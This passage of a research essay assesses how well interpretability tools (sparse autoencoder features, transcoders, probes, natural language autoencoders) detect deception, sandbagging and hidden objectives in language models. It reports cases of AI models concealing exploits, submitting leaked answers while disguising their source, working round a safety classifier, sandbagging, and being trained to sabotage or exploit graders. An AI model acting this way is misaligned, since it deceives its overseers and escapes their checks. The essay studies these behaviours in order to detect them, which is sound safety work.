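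The model still falsely claimed to be a Snail whether the feature labelled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" was set to −1 or +1. The tool itself worked, since suppressing a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

The appendix lists some exceptions. Suppressing three features together sometimes prevented the lie, but the text became barely coherent. Turning up a feature for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Turning up "people falling for deception or trickery" made the model lie on prompts where it had been honest. So at least one feature with a relevant label could cause lying, even though suppressing such features did not prevent it. DeLeeuw and colleagues also suggest that lying may be so closely tied to playing the game that adjusting a feature can't remove the lying without breaking the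 model's ability to play.

Suppressing a single feature is a weak test of whether a model needs a representation of deception, since related features can serve the same function. The game also makes "I am a Snail" the winning answer, and the instructions tell the model to play ruthlessly to win. The model could reach that answer by working out what the other players want to hear, without relying on any representation of the answer as a lie. Still, an auditor who tried to make this model honest by turning down its deception features would have failed.

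The team told the models to win at any cost, so, as it acknowledges, the experiment can't show whether models deceive spontaneously. Bluffing is also part of the game, and it isn't clear that a model playing its assigned role is doing the same thing as one that hides a mistake from its user.

### What separated the insider traders

The same team reports a more hopeful result from a different task. They wrote 149 prompts designed to elicit insider trading from Llama 70B, and sorted the responses into those that made the trade, those that found a trade without making it, and everything else, which they counted as refusals. Most were refusals. They then compared average feature activity between the trades and the refusals, without choosing features by label. In two-dimensional plots, the two groups formed visibly different clusters, both for an SAE on Llama 8B and for one on Llama 70B.

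This separation probably has nothing to do with deception. The features that differed most in the smaller model had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data", "securities market regulation" and "trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order contains a quantity and a trading command, and a refusal usually doesn't. If the activity came from the prompts instead, it could reflect the stock phrases the team combined to build them. Also, trading on a tip is misconduct, but it is deception only if the model hides it from someone.

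Choosing the features that differ most out of about 65,000 also makes some separation likely by chance. If a difference of a given size had a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising in any one feature, about 65 features would show it even if none tracked the model's choice. An auditor would need to know the accuracy on prompts that weren't used to choose the features, which DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report.

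### Ten features that ended concealment

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, 2026), a study of the small Chinese model Qwen3-4B, seems to show the opposite. It used transcoders, which are related to SAEs. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, whereas a transcoder predicts the output of one of a layer's processing blocks from its input, so its features describe what the block computes. Researchers can estimate how strongly each feature contributes to later ones and draw a graph of these connections from the words of the prompt to the answer.

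Each of the 100 prompts gave the model a random string, such as "xhf2l1jk", with an instruction to keep it hidden, private or confidential. The user then asked for the string. Lim and colleagues counted an answer as deceptive if it didn't reveal the string. They traced the graphs from words such as "hidden", noted features connected with secrecy, concealment or negation, and steered each one. They kept the 112 features that flipped the model's answer when steered. The main test used the ten of these that appeared in the most prompts.

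Steering the ten features negatively made the model reveal the string in every case where it had concealed it, and never made it conceal the string. Steering them positively made the model conceal the string in 21% of the cases where it had revealed it, but also made it reveal the string in 50% of the cases where it had concealed it.

"Suppressing" is too mild a word for the negative edit. If a feature's normal strength is $x$, the team changed it to

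$$x - 5x = -4x$$

Ablation would have set the feature to zero. A strength of $-4x$ pushes the activation four times as hard as the feature normally does, in the opposite direction, and a transcoder feature may never take a negative value by itself. The experiment shows that a large edit along these directions makes the model talk, but not that removing the features would.

The comparison with other features is also weaker than it looks. The chosen ten features clearly beat the controls, which were 100 groups of ten drawn from the other 102 features. But the edits multiplied each feature's activation, which has no effect when the feature is inactive. The chosen features were active in 55% to 95% of the prompts and the others less often, so in many prompts the control edits would have changed fewer features. Some of the difference may therefore reflect how often the features are active rather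 than what they do. A fairer control would use features that are equally active on these prompts but unrelated to secrecy.

Lim and colleagues also singled out a pair of features, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality". Negative steering of this pair ended concealment in all cases, compared with an average of 45.8% of cases for the 28 pairs they could make from the other eight features. They report a p-value below 0.001, but ranking one pair against 28 others can't give a value below 1/29, or about 0.03, so the smaller figure must rest on some assumption about how the control results are distributed. Since the control pairs also ended concealment almost half the time on average, either many features contribute to secrecy or large edits easily disrupt it.

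The selection was also circular. Lim and colleagues kept features because steering them flipped answers to prompts of this kind, then tested them by steering on the same kind of prompt. This is a reasonable way to find features that control a behaviour, but it can't show that a feature already labelled "deception" would have worked.

The larger difficulty is that a model can show the behaviour being tested without lying. A model that answers "I can't share that" has kept a secret on instruction, as a bank's chatbot should, without saying anything false. The two best features have labels about secrecy, which is what the task required. DeLeeuw and colleagues also found that the feature that fired during the game was a secrecy feature. Together, the studies suggest that secrecy features respond when a model has something to conceal, but neither shows that these features distinguish lying from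 discretion.

### Features during real incidents

The most relevant evidence comes from Anthropic, which has looked at features while its own models misbehaved in training and in everyday internal use. For the *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026), researchers used an SAE trained on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. They used it to monitor many training transcripts for unusual activity and to examine individual incidents in detail.

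For the monitoring, they started with a list of concepts, including deception and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored), and found features for them by comparing matched pairs of texts. They then sampled training transcripts, recorded each feature's highest activation in each transcript, and flagged the transcript if that value was in the top 1% of a reference set. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about it. People reviewed the most worrying of the rest.

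The discarding step was needed because the features respond to the concept as well as the conduct, so they also fire on stories and articles. The features narrowed the search, and Claude then read the transcripts to separate misconduct from stories. Anthropic does not report how many flags it discarded, or how often misconduct occurred in transcripts that no feature flagged, so neither precision nor sensitivity is known. Flags also accumulate as an auditor watches more features. With 100 independent features, each set to flag 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 63% of those transcripts would set off at least one, since 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.63.

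The monitoring did find a "strategic manipulation" feature firing as the model searched a computer's files for the criteria that would decide its score. The model eventually found them. A feature for guilt and shame over wrongdoing fired in a much less serious case, when a bug had left the model without its deletion tool and it emptied the files it was supposed to delete.

Two incidents with earlier versions of the model come closer to deception. In one, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it inserted code into a configuration file to gain extra privileges. It designed the code to remove itself after running and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. Features for strategic manipulation fired as the model ran the cleanup commands, and one for concealed or deceptive actions fired as it wrote the line that activated the exploit.

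In the other incident, researchers had told the model not to read certain database records, which contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it wrote an overly broad search that returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features for cheating and for possessing privileged information fired strongly once the answer had appeared. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing its source, and widened the margin of error so that the result would look "tight but not implausibly tight". Features for avoiding suspicion and for strategic manipulation were active as it did this.

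This is better input-side evidence than a list of the examples that activate a feature most strongly, because the topic stayed the same while the model's conduct changed. The features were off during an apparent accident and on during a cover-up. But the model was also reasoning aloud about how its answer would look, so the features might have been responding to those words. An auditor reading the transcript would have noticed the cover-up anyway.

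In a third case, a safety classifier stopped the model from writing a setting into a script that would skip permission checks. The model agreed that the block was right, then left a place for the setting and told the user in a comment to add it. Features for evasion and secrecy fired as it wrote the comment, which didn't mention hiding or evading anything, so they were apparently responding to more than the words. But the model was explaining the workaround to the user in plain text, and other evidence from its activations suggested that it represented the workaround as legitimate. The features correctly indicated that the model was getting round a check, but an auditor who took "secrecy" as a sign of deceiving the user would have been wrong.

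### How much the corroboration adds

That other evidence came from an activation verbaliser, a version of the model trained to describe activations in words. During the self-deleting exploit, the verbaliser described the model's action as a "cleanup to avoid detection". Anthropic warns that the verbaliser can invent details, but treats repeated mentions of a concept as solid evidence that the activations represent it.

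If the verbaliser and the SAE agree, a feature is less likely to be an artefact of one dictionary, but the model may still not have been deceiving anyone. Both methods use the same model's activations, and a model thinking about how an observer might see a file could produce activity that both label as concealment. The researchers also chose these incidents because the behaviour was alarming. An auditor would want to know how often a "manipulation" feature fires during equally complicated work in which the model hides nothing before deciding how far to trust it.

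Steering provided another check. In one incident, a user wanted the model to sign and submit some code, but the model lacked the credentials and eventually tried to extract them from another program's live memory. Steering negatively with a feature for unsafe and risky code stopped this, and the model tried ordinary methods instead. Surprisingly, steering positively also stopped it, because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderate positive steering made misconduct more common, but stronger steering made it rarer.

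Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden act and its wrongness, so weak steering evokes the act and strong steering triggers a refusal. It cites the ten emotion directions most similar to the feature, which were all unpleasant and intense, though even the closest had a cosine similarity of only 0.13. The result resembles the one from Qwen3-4B, where steering secrecy features in either direction could end concealment. An auditor who turns up a "deception" feature to test whether the model can deceive could therefore get a refusal and draw the wrong conclusion. Testing several strengths in both directions would reveal the problem.

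Anthropic's researchers also found that the influence of individual features often shifted as the model's training continued, so a feature that passed a steering test on one version may behave differently in the released version.

### From features to trained probes

Two months later, Anthropic had changed its monitoring. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the researchers trained probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, evaluation awareness and various emotions. They had previously monitored a sample of transcripts, but they ran these probes on every transcript for most of the later stages of training. To examine flagged transcripts, they relied mainly on natural language autoencoders, a development of the verbaliser that the next section covers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, reports only readings from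 such autoencoders in its section on the model's internals.

Anthropic reports that researchers could not use SAEs to measure a concept related to deception, the model's awareness that something is grading its work, although they found signs of it with the newer method and with probes. Anthropic suggests that either the dictionary had no suitable feature or the procedure for interpreting features missed it, and that a concept with so many parts may need more targeted training data. Anthropic does not say that deception features failed, but deceiving a particular person about a particular thing is also a complicated concept, so the same problem could affect it.

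A probe's name needs as much checking as a feature's label. A probe that Anthropic built to detect boredom flagged a transcript in which the model found a finished solution in a project's history, copied from it, and didn't mention the source when presenting the result. The flag was useful, but not as a sign of boredom. As with the features, Anthropic reports striking cases but no error rates for its dishonesty probe. Anthropic did avoid using the scores as a direct training signal. If it had penalised the model whenever a probe or feature fired, the model might have learned to avoid triggering the detector without becoming more honest.

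### What the studies tested

The studies of features differ most in how they chose the features and what they counted as deception. They have similar gaps in their evidence:

| Study | Texts on which features fire | Changing features | Retraining the dictionary | Matching in other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Strongest examples | Steering | Not for these features | No |
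| DeLeeuw and colleagues | Activity during lies, without counts | Steering | No | No |
| Lim and colleagues | Share of secret-keeping prompts | Steering | No | No |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview | Incidents and flagged transcripts | Steering | Not reported | Not reported |

DeLeeuw and colleagues used more than one language model but didn't match features between them. The lack of retraining matters most for their negative result, because another dictionary trained on the same model might contain a feature that fires on the lies. For the positive results, the main gap is on the input side, where nobody has reported how often a deception feature fires on a large set of the model's own lies and on a matched set of its honest answers.

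### Do supervised probes do better?

Researchers have made that comparison for probes. A probe learns from examples already labelled honest or deceptive, so it doesn't depend on a dictionary containing the right feature. But it will use any difference between the two sets, including topic or tone. When Templeton and colleagues built simple probes from the same few examples they had used to find their features, they could not interpret the resulting directions and in most cases could not steer with them. They note that probes might do better with more data.

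In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B. One set of training data contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and another used simple role-play. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, such as hiding insider trading and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. Given one deceptive and one honest response, the probe scored the deceptive one higher 96% to 99.9% of the time, depending on the dataset. With the threshold set so that 1% of ordinary chats triggered it, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses.

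This is much stronger input-side evidence than any of the feature studies provides. But the ordinary chats had nothing to do with deception, so they belong with the recipe in the earlier table. An auditor can't tell from the 1% figure how often the probe would fire on an honest summary of a fraud trial. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the probe's performance insufficient for a robust defence.

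*Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) later tested three lie-detection methods, some of which read activations, on 72,863 lies and honest responses from four open models, with less encouraging results. The methods systematically missed certain kinds of lie, especially those that nobody could have recognised from the transcript alone, which are the ones an auditor most needs to look inside the model to detect.

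### Finding lies that are known to be lies

All of these tests require knowing which responses are deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers currently lack examples they can label with enough confidence. A false statement is easy to identify when there is a record of the facts. To call it deceptive, researchers also need to know that the model represented it as false and made it in order to mislead. Those are facts about the model's internal state, which is what the detector is supposed to reveal.

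Researchers usually solve this by telling the model to lie or giving it a role in which lying is expected. They then know why the answer is false, but the detector may learn to recognise the instruction or the role. The Secret Agenda game has this problem. MASK, an honesty benchmark, reduces the uncertainty about belief by asking a model what it thinks and then checking whether it contradicts itself under pressure. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 sometimes wrote that the moon landing was faked after recognising in its reasoning that this was untrue. But it did so because the prompt asked for the claim and it judged the harm to be low, which may have little in common with hiding a mistake on its own initiative.

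Using a white-box tool to label the examples would be circular. In one coding session, an early version of Mythos 5.1 wrote that a strategy had won "in my runs", though it had no means of running anything. It is clear from the session's record that the statement was false, but the evidence that the model knew this came from a reading of its activations, so a researcher couldn't use the case to check whether such readings are accurate.

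Studying unprompted behaviour can partly avoid this problem. Anthropic gives its models coding tasks with the solution left somewhere in the project, and records whether they tell the user when they use it. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked solution without saying so 70.1% of the time. An auditor could compare these sessions with ones in which the model disclosed that it had used a leaked solution. The topic and the temptation would be nearly the same in both, nobody would have told the model to lie, and the auditor could check the record to see what it did. If a "concealment" feature fired much more in the sessions without disclosure, before the model wrote its final report, that would be good evidence that the feature tracks conduct. However, in some of those sessions the model might not have thought the source worth mentioning, so even a perfect deception feature would stay off in them.

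## Have features helped auditors find what a model was hiding?

In most of the incidents that Anthropic examined, the transcript alone would have revealed the misconduct. An auditor wants features to reveal something that nobody has noticed, and researchers use auditing games to test whether they can. One team trains a model to have a secret aim or behaviour, and auditors who don't know what it is try to find it. Since the team knows the answer, it can measure how often each tool leads an auditor to it. Features have contributed to some successes, but simpler methods have usually done as well or better.

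### A model that exploits its graders

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) set up the best-known game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model's secret aim concerned reward models, the networks that developers use to score a chat model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a version built on Claude Haiku 3.5 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Its training data included invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that listed 52 biases common to all reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these biases and to hide that it was doing so. To win, an auditor had to discover the motive behind all the odd habits, so noticing chocolate in every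 recipe was not enough.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found the hidden objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in these early games depended heavily on access to the model's training data, even when auditors used SAE features. This became clear in July 2025, when *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced the human teams with AI agents. The agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the fake documents, but failed with an SAE trained on text that left those documents out.

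The SAE may therefore have worked as a complicated way to search the training data. If a feature fires on passages about reward-model bias, an auditor who reads its strongest examples is reading the incriminating documents. Ordinary search can also find them. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later let agents search the text that contained the fake study, the agents often typed "reward model" and found the study almost immediately. Marks and colleagues also introduced a method that needs neither features nor training data. The auditor has the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which can reveal what it has learned to hide when speaking as the assistant.

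### Fifty-six models and thirteen sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models, because a single model can't show which tools work in general. They trained each copy of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests or inventing citations about AI safety. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with sample conversations that showed it or with 40,000 documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder or a tougher method, so each behaviour had four versions.

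The auditor was an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could talk to the model in all 13 set-ups and had one extra tool in 12 of them. It investigated every model 16 times per set-up and made ten guesses each time. An investigation counted as a success if any guess was right.

| What the agent had besides conversation | Success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
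| The model's version of the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Forced opening words for the model's answer, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The best tool succeeded partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. On models trained on documents, it succeeded in 83% to 87% of runs, perhaps because a model trained on thousands of descriptions of its own behaviour will sometimes produce another when it continues raw text. On models trained on conversations and given the tougher training against confessing, no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

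The SAE tool helped little on any type of model. It ran the model on 50 generic prompts, listed the 50 strongest features at each token, and dropped tokens where the features had no common theme. It helped with one behaviour, a bias against AI regulation that appears when the model discusses particular laws. In one version of this model, the agent found the bias in 1 of 16 runs through conversation alone. With the SAE tool, it saw features for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the bias in 8 of 16 runs. With each of three other tools, it found the bias in 14 or 15.

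The comparison may understate how useful features are. The agent could give the helper model a hint and get new prompts that followed up a lead, whereas the SAE tool described the model's activity on generic prompts. Some planted behaviours appear only in narrow circumstances. One model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treats everyone else normally, so generic prompts might never activate the relevant features. AuditBench is good evidence that this way of giving features to an agent doesn't work, but weaker evidence about features in general.

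### Why good evidence may not lead to the answer

Some tools found the right evidence, but the agent still failed to identify what the model was hiding. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that handled only the test cases. The SAE found directly relevant features, for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never checked for the cheating. Confirming that evidence fits a hypothesis is much easier than coming up with the hypothesis.

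A tool can also distract the agent from what it would otherwise have done. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as agents with no tool, and many used those questions to follow up ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Steering models towards honesty often produced confessions to faults the models didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads. The agent also left some tools unused. It never tried text completion in two thirds of the runs that offered it without a helper.

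A person may be better than an automated agent at spotting the one piece of evidence that matters. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated agent tested all five models and summarised each transcript. The summaries almost always noted sabotage when it occurred, but the agent's overall reports clearly exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A human researcher who read the highest-scoring transcripts identified all five models correctly within two hours.

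That audit succeeded without using features. It was also easier than most, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide their behaviour and one of them wrote about its hidden goal in its reasoning.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Auditors have had more success with features when they could compare a model before and after some training. A model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can become malicious in general, which is called emergent misalignment. After researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it told a user to rob a bank when the user needed money.

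Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the cause with an SAE of 2.1 million features. For each feature, they measured the change in its average activation on 44 test prompts:

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

They took the 1,000 features that had increased most, steered with each, and kept the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment. They limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent.

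The feature with the strongest effect fires on quotations from morally dubious characters and on prompts that try to bypass a model's safeguards by giving it a persona. The OpenAI team called it the "toxic persona" feature. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed them. The change in its activation also separated all the misaligned models from all the aligned ones among the fine-tunes the team compared.

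This is stronger evidence than steering alone, because the toxic persona feature had also become more active in models that misbehaved without any steering, and pushing against it reduced that misbehaviour. The steering result alone could reflect a pathway the model doesn't normally use, since it came from trying 1,000 features and keeping the most effective. The feature doesn't account for all of emergent misalignment. Steering with it led to more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with a feature for sarcasm and satire could produce those errors.

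An auditor searching the labels for signs of misalignment would have missed several of the ten features, such as those labelled "understatement", "conflict in fiction" and "first person narrative". A follow-up, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), ranks features by a similar comparison, but researchers then choose among the top 200 by description, favouring those about harmful content or manipulative language. This makes the list easier to read but risks discarding features whose descriptions sound harmless.

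The toxic persona feature also gave early warning of misalignment. Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad examples in different proportions. When only 5% were bad, the feature's activation rose substantially, though the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad examples for health advice and 75% for code. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, which scored 0% on the same test but was more deceptive on others.

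Wang and colleagues call this a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew what the misbehaviour was and had prompts that reliably produced it, as did the researchers who built the reference feature atlas. The fine-tuning was short and narrow, so the change they were looking for was probably one of the largest in the model. When they ranked features using only the fine-tuning data, without the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. An auditor could read 100 features, but testing which of them matter still required knowing what misbehaviour to measure.

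### Hidden abilities

A model may also hide what it can do by performing worse on a test than it is able to, which is called sandbagging. This could lead a developer to release a dangerous model with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models. Two underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password, which let the builders prove that the ability was there. The other three did not sandbag, but could have odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the auditors.

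The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and running deception probes, and classified one model correctly. They wrongly labeled all three innocent models as sandbaggers and missed one of the actual sandbaggers. If they had labeled every model innocent, they would have been right about three. The probes flagged one of the sandbaggers on many tests, but the innocent models' unusual behavior also triggered them. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), such probes also perform differently from model to model.

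The auditors didn't try SAEs during the game, because training one for each model would have taken too long. Afterwards, when everyone knew the answers, the researchers applied an existing SAE for Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which they had made both sandbaggers. Features for programming errors, hedging and refusal were more prominent in the sandbaggers than in the original Llama. But the original's top feature on the tests was for explaining why it couldn't fulfil an unethical request, although it hadn't refused anything. An auditor who saw this might have wrongly concluded that the original was sandbagging.

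A feature for admitting possible mistakes looked more promising. In one sandbagging model, Cedar, it activated more on tests than in ordinary chats, and the gap was larger than in the original Llama. But the gap was larger partly because the feature activated unusually little in Cedar's ordinary chats. Its activation also correlated only weakly with the amount of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues were divided on whether SAEs would have helped the auditors, who didn't have the original model for comparison.

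An auditor might instead search for features about dangerous subjects, such as computer hacking. Finding one would show that the model represents the subject, but not that it can break into a computer, which takes a long series of correct steps. The same feature should fire on a news report about a cyberattack, and a model needs some representation of hacking even to refuse to help with it.

One test of the password-protected models, for example, was a set of hacking puzzles. A feature for hacking would presumably fire on a puzzle with or without the password, because the subject is the same, but the model solves far more puzzles when it has the password. Steering with the feature might make the model talk about hacking, but the auditor would still have to check whether the model could solve a puzzle.

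The strongest evidence in the game came from performance after training. In the second phase, the auditors could train the models, and a single correct demonstration of a task was enough to restore a sandbagger's full performance on it. One example is unlikely to teach a model to solve hacking puzzles in general, so a large jump implies that the model already had most of the ability. Some innocent models improved too, which is partly why the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. These mistakes matter less to an auditor who wants to know how dangerous a model is, because the higher score is the relevant one whether or not the model was hiding anything.

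The auditor still has to choose the right task to train on. The other sandbagger, Oak, underperformed only on the hacking puzzles. Training it on other tasks didn't improve its score on them, and the auditors declared it innocent. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model with its own reasons for sandbagging might resist this kind of training, whereas theirs had only learned to respond to a password.

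### Activations in plain English

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method that does without a dictionary of features. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, describes an activation in sentences. It consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The verbaliser $V$ receives an activation $\mathbf{h}$ and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor $R$ reads only those passages and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average error

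$$\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(V(\mathbf{h})) \rVert^2$$

The finished NLAs recover 60% to 80% of the variance. As with an SAE, this objective doesn't require the output to be meaningful or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude, then penalised the verbaliser when its output differed too much from that style.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports a test on the model with the reward-model biases, with an AI agent as the auditor. Agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs without seeing any training data. Without an NLA, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical successful run, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions of the model's activations, and found the chocolate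 described as a known reward-model bias.

The SAE in this experiment had features for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the general idea of a reward-model bias. Neither the SAE nor the NLA had been trained on the fake documents, but the NLA started as a copy of the model, which had been trained on them. This gave the NLA an advantage that an SAE can't have, and that an auditor of a real model could also use.

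The choice of layer would be harder to reproduce. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, and an auditor who didn't know the answer wouldn't know which layer to choose. The agents also failed in at least 85% of runs, and the NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd habits they found.

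### How the researchers checked the descriptions

A verbaliser can invent quite specific details. One description attributed the words "Wearing my white jacket" to a passage that didn't contain them. Statements repeated over several tokens were more likely to be true, which gives some support to Anthropic's practice of trusting repeated mentions. Statements about general themes were also more reliable than specific details. The researchers treat the descriptions as sources of hypotheses and look for confirmation elsewhere.

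An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the user's supposed native language well before it answered, so the researchers suspected faulty training examples. They found prompts that had been translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language.

In another case, features helped to check an explanation suggested by another tool, the NLA. Researchers rigged a calculation tool to return 492 when the right answer was 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The NLA's output suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that. SAE features supported this. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the model read the question, and in a graph of the connections between features, it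 outweighed the tool's result. The NLA's output also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive.

Steering is a third kind of check. When the model was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the researchers changed the NLA's description to mention a mouse, converted both versions back into activations, and steered the model with the difference between them. The edit worked about half the time. In another test, a prompt promised a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model much more likely to give an odd number.

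### Does a good reconstruction make a description true?

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests the wrong thing, because a description can identify an activation correctly and still be wrong about what it does. Suppose an NLA writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and reflects a decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the part about "sorry" to rebuild the activation, so the score might be just as good even if the part about softening bad news were false.

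The researchers' own results fit this argument. Deleting true statements from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was noisy, and the rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training. All of those statements were about the text the model had read, and nobody has measured how often an NLA is wrong about the model's reasons.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for evidence besides a good reconstruction, because they never claimed that reconstruction alone proves a description correct. Šekrst and Geld reply that such evidence is hardest to get where auditors need it most. For example, researchers can't look up whether a model secretly believes that someone is testing it, the way they can look up a faulty training example.

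This matters because NLAs often suggest that models recognise when they are being tested. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16% of transcripts showed signs that Claude recognised the test, though it never said so. In real conversations, the figure was under 1%. The rate rose when researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested and generally fell when they made the tests more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and real use. But it could be a representation of artificial-looking prompts, which would respond to all these changes in the same way even if the model had no belief about being tested.

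As with a feature's label, an auditor needs a case that separates the two explanations, such as a prompt that looks artificial but that the model has good reason to think is real. Šekrst and Geld want auditors to test at least a sample of an NLA's explanations by changing the activation and checking whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts. They would also separate the part of a description that identifies an activation from the part that explains it, and call the explanation a hypothesis until it passes such a test.

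NLAs can miss things as well as invent them. In a test where Claude could blackmail an engineer, it sometimes wrote that the situation looked like a test. The NLA detected this awareness less often than a reader of the transcript would have. The researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long answer, but even tokens right next to the written suspicion produced descriptions that didn't mention it. Describing every token would take a lot of compute, since each description is about 500 tokens long.

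### Judging tools by what they achieve

If a method finds hidden behaviour, an auditor may not care whether its features are the model's real units. Google DeepMind's interpretability team took roughly this view in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (late 2025). The team had spent much of 2024 improving how accurately SAEs reconstruct activations, and concluded that this work had taught it little about whether SAEs were useful. It learned more from tasks with a measurable result. For example, it had expected probes built on a few SAE features to work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but they mostly didn't.

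The team now recommends choosing a task that stands in for a real safety goal and trying the simplest methods on it first. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* suggests starting with prompting, steering, probing and reading the model's written reasoning, and using more complex tools only if those fail. Its main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour, largely because it had become good at recognising them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction for this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, notes that simple steering worked better here than more complex methods.

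By this standard, AuditBench supports giving an agent a helper model before an SAE, and the persona features support keeping an SAE for comparing versions of a model. Grounding still matters, mainly because it affects how well a tool will work on the next case. A feature is more likely to keep working when the prompts change if it succeeded because it reflects what the model uses, rather than because of a quirk of the test.

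Critics of the pragmatic approach doubt that task scores will lead to understanding. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the two goals don't coexist in practice, because researchers keep whatever beats the simple baselines and drop work that might have explained the model. It says that NLAs fail at both, because nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a description, and the verbaliser may invent the thoughts an auditor wants to monitor. That seems too harsh, because NLAs did improve the agents' results in the auditing game. But a score is only as informative as its task, and almost every hidden-aim task with a known answer uses behaviour that somebody planted.

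Methods that find planted behaviour may not find behaviour that arises by itself. Sheshadri and colleagues say their narrowly fine-tuned models may be unusually easy to audit, and the same doubt applies to the tests of the reference feature atlas. But planting could also make some audits harder. Taylor and colleagues trained their sandbaggers to underperform without reasoning about it, so the models may have had no clear representation of what they were doing for a probe or feature to detect. In AuditBench, results from one way of planting a behaviour didn't carry over to another. Tools that read or changed activations raised average success from 40% to 47% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but lowered it slightly when that training was tougher.

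The switch into Russian is the best evidence here from behaviour that nobody planted. An interpretability tool suggested a cause, and the training data confirmed it. But the model hadn't tried to hide the problem, which was obvious to anyone who received an answer in the wrong language. The researchers could also search the training data, which outside auditors often can't do.

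## How much do a flagged feature and an empty search tell an auditor?

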